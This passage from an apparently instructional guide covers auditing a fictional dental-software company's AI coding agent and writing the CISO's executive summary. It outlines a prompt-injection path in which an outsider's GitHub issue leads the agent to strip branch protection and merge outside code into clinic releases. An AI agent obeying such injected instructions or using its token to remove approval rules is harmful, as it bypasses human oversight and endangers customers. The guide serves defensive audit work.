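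Expected loss works less well for the open workflow. Nobody has a reliable yearly rate for attacks on one company's workflow, and an attacker who finds it may keep trying until an attack works. Expected loss also doesn't show whether a loss could ruin the company. A 1% chance of losing $8 million has the same expected loss as a certain bill for $80,000, but only the first could put a small company out of business.

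The rating scale is quicker and needs no invented probabilities, so it makes sense to use it for every finding and calculate expected loss only for findings whose repairs are expensive enough to debate. Several Medium findings do not add up to a High one, and adding the expected losses of findings that lead to the same incident would count that incident more than once.

### When findings combine

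The connector's repository is one of the six where the agent can edit branch protection. Its workflow also uses the app token that carries this permission, because the team wanted the agent's commits to start the tests. Together, the two findings give an outsider a path to customers:

1. The outsider opens an issue containing an instruction, and the agent obeys it.
2. The agent's token removes the approval rule from the main branch.
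3. The same token merges the outsider's code.
4. The nightly release sends that code to the clinics.

Only the approval rule kept the open workflow at High rather than Critical, and the permission to edit rules lets the agent remove it. Together, the two findings form a path that meets the definition of Critical, although neither does alone. An auditor who rated only the individual findings would have given the company 30 days to fix one and 90 days to fix the other.

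The auditor tested the path in parts. The agent obeyed an outsider in the scratch copy, and the auditor then sent requests directly with an identical token to remove the rule and merge a harmless change. The report should say that nobody ran the whole path from a single issue, but this evidence is enough to act on.

The report ranks the combined path first, followed by the open workflow, the missing approvals and rule editing. The open workflow ranks above the missing approvals because anyone can start it. The three findings keep their own ratings, which will apply once the combined path is closed. Breaking any one link closes the path, so the company should start with the quickest fix, removing the permission from this workflow's token. It can then redesign the workflow within the 30 days.

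To find such combinations, the auditor can take each control that lowered a rating and check whether another finding defeats it. This is much faster than comparing every finding with every other.

### Testing management's reply

GAO requires the report to summarise the views of the responsible officials. Their reply is also evidence, though from people with an interest in the result, so the auditor tests any factual claim in it before the report goes out. Harrow Lane's managers made three:

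| Reply | Test | What the report records |
|---|---|---|
| "The connector's workflow can no longer edit the rules." | Repeat the rule change with the workflow's new token | GitHub refused the change, so the combined path is closed. The token can still write code, so the open workflow remains High. |
| "The 19 changes that only an agent approved were corrections to documentation." | Read the lists of changed files | This was true of 12. The other seven changed code, and one of them contained a flaw. |
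| "The agent needs to edit the rules in the other five repositories until March." | Ask which task needs the permission, and search the log for its use | The managers named a planned migration. The agent made no rule changes during the quarter. |

The first reply describes a real repair, which the IIA requires the report to acknowledge. The auditor should still record the original Critical rating, with the repair date beside it, so that the board knows the path had been open.

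The second reply does not change the count of 60, because Harrow Lane's policy makes no exception for documentation. The company could reasonably add one in response to the 12 harmless changes, but it would apply only to later merges.

In the third case, the managers want to **accept the risk** temporarily. The report records which executive accepted it, the reason and the end date. If the head of internal audit thinks the risk exceeds what the company is willing to bear, the IIA says to raise it with senior management, then with the board if it is still unresolved. The auditor does not have to resolve the risk, but should not quietly lower the rating to avoid an argument.

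Managers may accept the facts but dispute a rating. The auditor can then ask which part of the rating's definition does not apply, and correct the rating if the managers are right. If the two sides still disagree, the IIA allows both to attach a formal statement to the report.

Each open finding needs a named owner and a planned completion date. The IIA also expects auditors to track progress and confirm the fix, checking more serious findings more thoroughly. If a date passes without progress, the auditors ask for an explanation, because a long enough delay can amount to accepting the risk without anyone saying so.

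Before closing the finding on missing approvals, the auditor retries a forbidden merge in several of the affected repositories, then runs the merge test on new work. A screenshot of the corrected template is not enough. The agent makes about 37 merges a week, based on 480 a quarter. If the old failure rate of 12.5% still applied and merges were independent, the chance of all 37 passing would be 0.875³⁷, or about 0.7%. A week without failures is therefore good evidence that the repair works, provided it includes merges in the repositories that failed before.

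## Writing the executive summary for the chief information security officer

After the auditor rates the findings, the chief information security officer (CISO) usually decides whether the agent keeps running while the managers fix them. The CISO may read only the first page of the report. According to *Write a Strong Executive Summary for Your Security Assessment Report*, most of the intended readers won't read the whole document, so the key points should fit on a single page that a non-technical executive can follow.

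### What the CISO has to decide

| Decision | What the CISO needs from the summary |
|---|---|
| Does the agent keep running? | The worst thing that could still happen, and any sign that it already has |
| Under what limits? | Each proposed limit, and the work it would slow down or stop |
| Who fixes what? | A named person, a date and a rough cost for each repair |
| What should other executives hear? | The effect on customers and the business, and what nobody knows yet |

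The CISO will repeat parts of the summary to people who know less about security, which affects the wording of the whole page. *Cyber security is a dark art* (Da Silva and Jensen, 2022) draws on interviews with 15 CISOs and six other senior leaders, mostly at multinationals based in the UK. One CISO said that naming a type of ransomware means nothing to executives, and instead explains how vulnerable the company is, what an attack might cost and what it would cost to reduce the risk. A chief executive wanted security messages to be "as simple as possible". Home Depot's CISO said in a 2019 report by the security testing company Synack that, in their experience, executives want to talk about risk, not security (quoted in CyberScoop's *How to demonstrate trust in cybersecurity practices with organization leaders*).

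One danger of simplifying, another CISO told Da Silva and Jensen, is that it is "very easy to mislead" a board that doesn't know enough to notice. A caveat in a footnote will probably be gone by the time the CISO's version reaches the board, so it is safer for the auditor to put it in the same sentence as the claim.

For *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) asked 15 practitioners from eight organisations what makes a good report on a security alert. They complained that many reports list facts without a conclusion. They wanted to know whether the problem was real, how urgent it was and why the analyst thought so. One wanted each action marked as either mandatory or to be done if resources allow. Another said that even a rough figure for the business impact made it easier to explain the situation and act.

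Most of these practitioners were analysts reading about single alerts, so their needs may differ from a CISO's. Da Silva and Jensen's interviewer was a practising CISO, which may have shaped the answers. Neither study tested whether one kind of summary leads to better decisions than another, but both support starting with the conclusion and its consequences.

### The order of the page

The CISO may stop reading at any point, so whatever the decisions depend on most comes first:

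1. **The overall conclusion** answers whether the controls work well enough for the agent to keep running.
2. **The decisions requested** come next, because a CISO who doesn't know what to decide can't tell which details matter.
3. **The main findings** give the reasons, each with its effect on the business.
4. **The controls that worked** show what the company can rely on during the repairs.
5. **What the auditor did not test** shows how far the conclusion reaches.
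6. **The actions** come last, with owners and dates, so that the CISO can follow them up.

The IIA requires nearly all of this in an auditor's final report, including the scope, its limits, the ranked findings and a conclusion about whether the controls are effective. Its standards don't require a particular order or a request for decisions. Its practice guide says the conclusion may come first in the executive summary. Slides from the IIA (2026) also emphasise a clear link between findings, impact and action plans. An auditor can provide this link by numbering each finding and reusing the number in the list of actions.

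The summary also has to make sense without the rest of the report, so it shouldn't rely on references such as "see finding 4.2". OWASP's *Reporting*, part of a widely used guide to testing web applications, recommends sections that a company can print separately and give to different teams.

### A complete example

This summary is for Harrow Lane, the invented company that makes software for dental clinics. The names and dates are invented too.

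> **Coding agent audit, July to September 2026**
> For the CISO, 1 December 2026
>
> **Conclusion**
> Our controls do not ensure that a person approves the code we send to clinics. The agent can keep running if you approve the limit in decision 1.
>
> **Decisions needed by 3 December**
> 1. We ask you to approve blocking outsiders from starting the agent until we fix finding 1. Customers with connector problems will wait longer for replies.
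> 2. The platform team has asked to let the agent edit approval rules in five repositories until 31 March. We recommend accepting only if every rule change triggers an alert.
> 3. We request that you ask the legal team whether we must tell clinics about finding 2.
>
> **Findings**
> 1. **High:** Anyone with a GitHub account can make the agent write code for the connector, which clinics install. Until 18 November, that code could have reached clinics without a person's approval. We rated that gap Critical, and it is now fixed.
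> 2. **High:** No person approved the final version of 60 of the agent's 480 changes (12.5%). Two of the 60 exposed private data, including patients' records. Developers have fixed both. We found no sign of misuse, but access logs begin only on 1 October.
> 3. **Medium:** The agent can switch off the approval rule in five repositories. We found no case of this in the July–September log.
>
> **What worked**
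> On 16 November, the connector's approval rule blocked our unapproved test merge.
>
> **Not tested**
> We did not check the 720 changes that people submitted, or read the code of the agent's other 420.
>
> **Actions**
> - Finding 1: Ana Ruiz will require staff agreement before the agent writes connector code, by 31 December.
> - Finding 2: Tom Ellery will require a person's approval of every final version, by 31 December. This will add about 60 hours of review a year.
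> - Finding 3: Tom Ellery will remove the agent's power to edit rules by 1 March, or by 31 March if you accept the platform team's request.

#### Why the auditor wrote it this way

The conclusion mentions clinics rather than branch protection because the CISO has to explain the problem to people who have never seen a GitHub settings page. It also avoids the phrase "unreviewed code", which would be wrong because an agent approved 19 of the 60 changes and people may have approved earlier versions of others. The auditor knows only that no person approved the final version.

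Each decision comes with its consequence or a recommendation. Customers may complain about slow replies if outsiders can no longer start the agent, so the CISO should know about the delay before approving that restriction. The decisions are due within two days because the open workflow remains a risk until somebody limits it, although the repairs may take a month or more. The question of whether clinics must be notified goes to lawyers because it depends on the law and the contracts, which the auditor hasn't assessed.

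The summary gives the number of hours the approvals take because that estimate is fairly solid. The range for the expected loss is too wide to explain on one page, so it belongs in the full report, where the CISO can find it if somebody disputes the extra reviews.

The summary gives the date and the test for the control that worked, because one blocked merge is not enough to show that "the connector is secure." According to NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), administrators sometimes tighten their settings for an assessment and restore the old ones afterwards. The guide long predates coding agents, but this advice still applies.

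Including what worked gives the board context. In GRC Report's *We Need Fair & Balanced Audit Reports*, Norman Marks argues that an accurate report can still mislead a board if it leaves out context, such as progress already made. If the summary omitted the November repair date, Harrow Lane's board might think outsiders could still get code to clinics without approval. However, "the team cooperated fully" doesn't belong under "What worked", because cooperation isn't a control.

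The auditor also left out the name of the workflow and the wording that made the agent obey. NIST warns that assessment records can give an attacker a blueprint for an attack, and people forward summaries more freely than full reports. Even this version should have a short distribution list until the company closes the workflow. The auditor will also need the list if a significant error turns up later, because the IIA requires a correction to everyone who received the original.

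Nothing in the executive summary should surprise the CISO. NIST advises assessors to tell the CISO about critical flaws as soon as they discover them, and Harrow Lane's auditor did so in November. Some heads of internal audit also discuss the likely conclusion with managers at the closing meeting. Managers can then correct facts before the report goes out, but they can't negotiate the conclusion.

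### A weak version and a better one

| Weak | Better |
|---|---|
| "The audit identified several weaknesses in the governance of AI-generated code, including stale approvals and excessive permissions. Management should strengthen its oversight of AI tools." | "No person approved the final version of 60 of the agent's 480 changes, and two of the 60 exposed private data. Tom Ellery will make a person's approval compulsory for every final version by 31 December." |

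A CISO could read the weak version and reasonably do nothing. It has no number to show the size of the problem, and a manager could claim to have strengthened oversight by holding a meeting. The better version gives a result that somebody can check on 1 January.

In its example of a purchasing review, the IIA's practice guide likewise recommends explaining that weak checks on vendors and contracts could let fraudulent contracts through, rather than writing only "Needs Improvement".

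### Translating technical facts

To translate a technical fact, the auditor asks who could do what, and to whom:

| Technical fact | Wording for the CISO | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| The workflow starts on any new issue and its token can write to "Contents" | Anyone with a GitHub account can make the agent write code for the connector | "Hackers can take over clinics' computers" |
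| `dismiss_stale_reviews_on_push` is `false` | An approval still counts after somebody changes the code | "Nobody reviews our code" |
| The app has write access to "Administration" | The agent can switch off the rule that requires an approval | "The agent is out of control" |
| A query for patients' records doesn't check which clinic is asking | One clinic could see another clinic's patients | "We have leaked patients' records" |

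Each entry in the third column either drops a condition, such as the approval rule that still protects the connector, or presents something possible as something that happened. These mistakes are easy to make because the wording sounds like business language. An engineer who knows the system should read the translations before the auditor sends them, because the CISO may not be able to spot the errors.

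Counts and their denominators need similar care. The auditor read only 60 of the 480 changes, so "two flaws in 480 changes" would wrongly imply that somebody had read them all.

Percentages can make a small test look precise. In the scratch copy, the agent obeyed an outsider's instruction in two of five attempts. If the auditor wrote "40%", a reader might take it for a measured success rate, but two successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The auditor should write "two of five" or, as the example does, leave the number out, since one success is enough to show that an outsider can get the agent to follow instructions.

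A second reader can also catch problems the author can't see. When Okada and colleagues tested their checklist for good reports, two experienced people applied it separately to ten real ones. They agreed on whether the reports met the requirement for a little over 60% of the items, and the researchers then refined the checklist's wording. An auditor could give the draft summary to a colleague from another department and ask what the CISO has to decide and what happens if the CISO does nothing. If the colleague gets either answer wrong, the draft needs more work.

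### "No sign of misuse" and "no misuse"

After reading that a flaw exposed patients' records, most executives will ask whether anybody used it. The auditor's answer depends on which records exist and whether the search would have recognised misuse:

| What the auditor did | What the auditor can write |
|---|---|
| Searched complete records in a way that would catch any misuse | "The records show no misuse between 15 August and 20 November." |
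| Searched incomplete records | "We found no sign of misuse after 1 October. Earlier logs no longer exist." |
| Did not search | "We have not checked for misuse." |

Harrow Lane is in the middle row. Suppose the flaw in patients' records reached clinics on 15 August and the developers fixed it on 20 November. The access logs cover only about the second half of that period, so if somebody misused the flaw once, on a random day, the search had roughly an even chance of finding it.

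That makes the clean search less reassuring than it sounds. If the CISO thought there was a 10% chance of misuse before the search, a clean result should lower it only to about 5%. (The chance that misuse occurred and the search missed it is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the chance that no misuse occurred is 0.90, so the chance of misuse after a clean search is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or 5.3%.) The 10% is invented, but a clean search can't lower any starting estimate by more than about half. If the CISO tells the clinics that "no misuse occurred" and evidence from August turns up later, the company will have made a false statement about patients' records.

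The open workflow needs even more cautious wording, because data could be stolen without leaving a trace in its logs. The auditor should state which records they searched, as well as the dates.

The same distinction applies to flaws in the code. Testers interviewed for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) worried about missing a flaw that an attacker would later exploit, and at least one said that motivation faded after three or four days on a monotonous test. The paper adds that testers with only partial knowledge of the software can't cover everything. The summary can therefore honestly say "We found no other flaws in the 60 changes," but not that the other 58 changes are safe.

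A specific limitation, such as "We did not check the 720 changes that people submitted," is more useful to the CISO than a general disclaimer because the CISO can respond by ordering another test. The IIA's practice guide says auditors give reasonable, not absolute, assurance and suggests a disclaimer that an audit isn't designed to find every deficiency. Lawyers may want that sentence, but it could appear unchanged in any report, so readers learn to skip it.

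Readers also need to know how the auditor tested. *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of security at small and medium-sized Danish companies, notes that penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) can vary widely in what they cover and how, so the recipient has to understand both. One participant argued that reports on these tests give only a brief picture of security. If the full list of tests won't fit on the page, the auditor should keep the gaps in testing that could change a decision and put the others in the full report.

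### Whether to give one overall rating

Harrow Lane's summary rates each finding but gives no overall rating, such as "Unsatisfactory". The IIA's standards allow a rating scale but don't require one.

A single rating is quick to read and lets a board compare this audit with others. According to the IIA's practice guide, boards commonly look closely at "unsatisfactory" audits and ask the responsible managers to present their plans. A CISO who needs money for repairs might welcome that attention. A defined scale also makes it harder for an auditor to hide bad news in a long, mildly worded paragraph.

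IIA Belgium's *Navigating Internal Audit Opinions and Ratings in Today's High-Stakes Environment* warns that combined ratings can hide "cracks" in particular areas, while separate ratings preserve the detail but can fragment a report. It also says that managers may become complacent if they always get "satisfactory", and that a bad rating can start a search for somebody to blame.

At Harrow Lane, the CISO might respond to a rating of "Unsatisfactory" by switching off the agent everywhere, although the urgent problem is in one workflow and a simple limit would contain it. If the rating were "Needs improvement", the CISO might wait until the next budget to act. The written conclusion avoids both outcomes by setting a condition for the agent's continued use.

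It therefore makes sense to write the conclusion as a sentence in every summary, and to add a rating only if the board already uses a defined scale across its audits. The company should set the rating thresholds before the audit. If one open High finding means "Unsatisfactory", Harrow Lane gets that rating, and the team's quick repair of the Critical path is no reason for the auditor to soften it. The IIA's guide says that an audit with one High finding and two Medium ones should get "needs improvement" at best, and Harrow Lane has two High findings.

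IIA Belgium also mentions ratings with a stated confidence, such as "Medium risk with low confidence". The reader still needs to know why the confidence is low, and a short reason such as "Access logs begin only on 1 October" is far more informative than the rating alone.

### Common failures

The summary should give the number of confirmed flaws and what they exposed. A statement like "The scanner raised 312 alerts" leaves the CISO to work out whether anything is wrong. In *Tips for Creating a Strong Cybersecurity Assessment Report*, SANS likewise recommends meaningful analysis instead of the tools' output. NIST says automated tools can produce many findings that need checking. Checking by hand is usually more accurate than running a second tool, which can repeat the first one's mistakes.

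The first page should list the three to five most serious findings, in order of severity, and include the number of others in the full report. If the auditor lists fifteen findings in the order of the tests, a CISO who has time to fix only one may choose the easiest.

An executive summary can hide the limits of an audit's scope. The first page might say the audit covered "the company's use of AI agents" when the auditor tested only one agent and doesn't say so until page 30. SANS advises auditors to document what they excluded and why. The reason matters because "we ran out of time" calls for a different response than "the team refused us access."

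The summary is better without general alarm about AI. Reports of agents breaking into other companies' systems may be true, but they aren't evidence about Harrow Lane. Some of the company's failures aren't specific to AI, since the faulty template also keeps old approvals valid on changes made by people. The auditor didn't test those people's 720 changes, so can't tell the CISO that the agent is worse than the developers. Frightening language might get a repair approved sooner, but it could also lead the company to ban the agent, and developers might then use one on their own laptops. Syslifters' *Executive summaries*, part of a handbook for security testers, recommends saying "how bad it really is" without exaggerating.

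Each recommendation should name an owner. "Management should review permissions" assigns the work to nobody. The auditor can't take it on, because the IIA makes managers responsible for fixing problems, and an auditor who made the fix would later have to judge their own work. If the managers can't agree on an owner, the auditor should write "no owner agreed" and add the choice of owner to the decisions the CISO has to make.

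### When the CISO owns the failed control

Suppose Harrow Lane's CISO had approved the repository template that lets agents' approvals count. The CISO would then be the main reader of a finding about their own decision. Da Silva and Jensen describe the CISO's position as precarious, because companies often blame the CISO when something goes wrong, and argue that this can motivate self-serving behaviour. A CISO could play down the finding to avoid blame, or exaggerate it to get a bigger budget.

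The auditor should still send the CISO the draft, because the CISO may know facts that the auditor has missed. The CISO can correct those facts and add a written response but shouldn't have the final word on the rating or the conclusion. Several other tasks have to move to somebody else:

| Task | Who does it at Harrow Lane |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the agent keeps running | The chief executive, with the CISO's advice |
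| Accept a risk that the template created | The chief executive, or the board if the risk exceeds what it is willing to bear |
| Receive the report | The CISO, the chief executive and the board's audit committee, on the same day |
| Repair the template | The platform team, which may still report to the CISO |
| Confirm the repair | An auditor who does not report to the CISO |

Sending the report to everyone on the same day prevents a private round of editing. The IIA requires the head of internal audit to send the results to people who can make sure they get proper consideration, and sending them only to a CISO with a stake in the outcome may not meet that requirement. The auditor can still prepare a shorter version for the board, because the IIA allows different versions for different readers. The versions can differ in detail, but the conclusion, ratings and limits on scope should be the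 same in each.

This works only if the auditor can reach those people without the CISO's permission. *Standards Update Mapping new to old* quotes the IIA's earlier definition of independence, which gives the head of internal audit direct and unrestricted access to senior management and the board. The current standards keep the idea. An outside consultant hired by the CISO has no such access by default. The contract should therefore name a second recipient before the work starts, because adding one will be much harder after the consultant has found something embarrassing.

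IIA's *Conformance Readiness Assessment* (2024) lists "professional courage" among the new requirements of the standards, meaning that auditors must communicate truthfully even in difficult situations. The auditor can make this easier by writing about the control and its cause rather than the CISO's character. For example, "The template lets an agent's approval count towards a merge" describes a problem the company can fix. If the CISO approved the template before the company had any agents, the auditor should include that too, because it shows that the problem arose because nobody reviewed the template when the agents arrived, not because the CISO was careless.

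In many companies, the people who audit the agents work for the CISO, so they are not independent of the person whose control failed. Their tests can still be good, and they may know the systems better than an outsider would. They should disclose on the first page that they report to the CISO, and have somebody outside the CISO's department repeat the most important tests. At Harrow Lane, that person could rerun the merge test on all 480 changes from GitHub's records and check whether the count is still 60.
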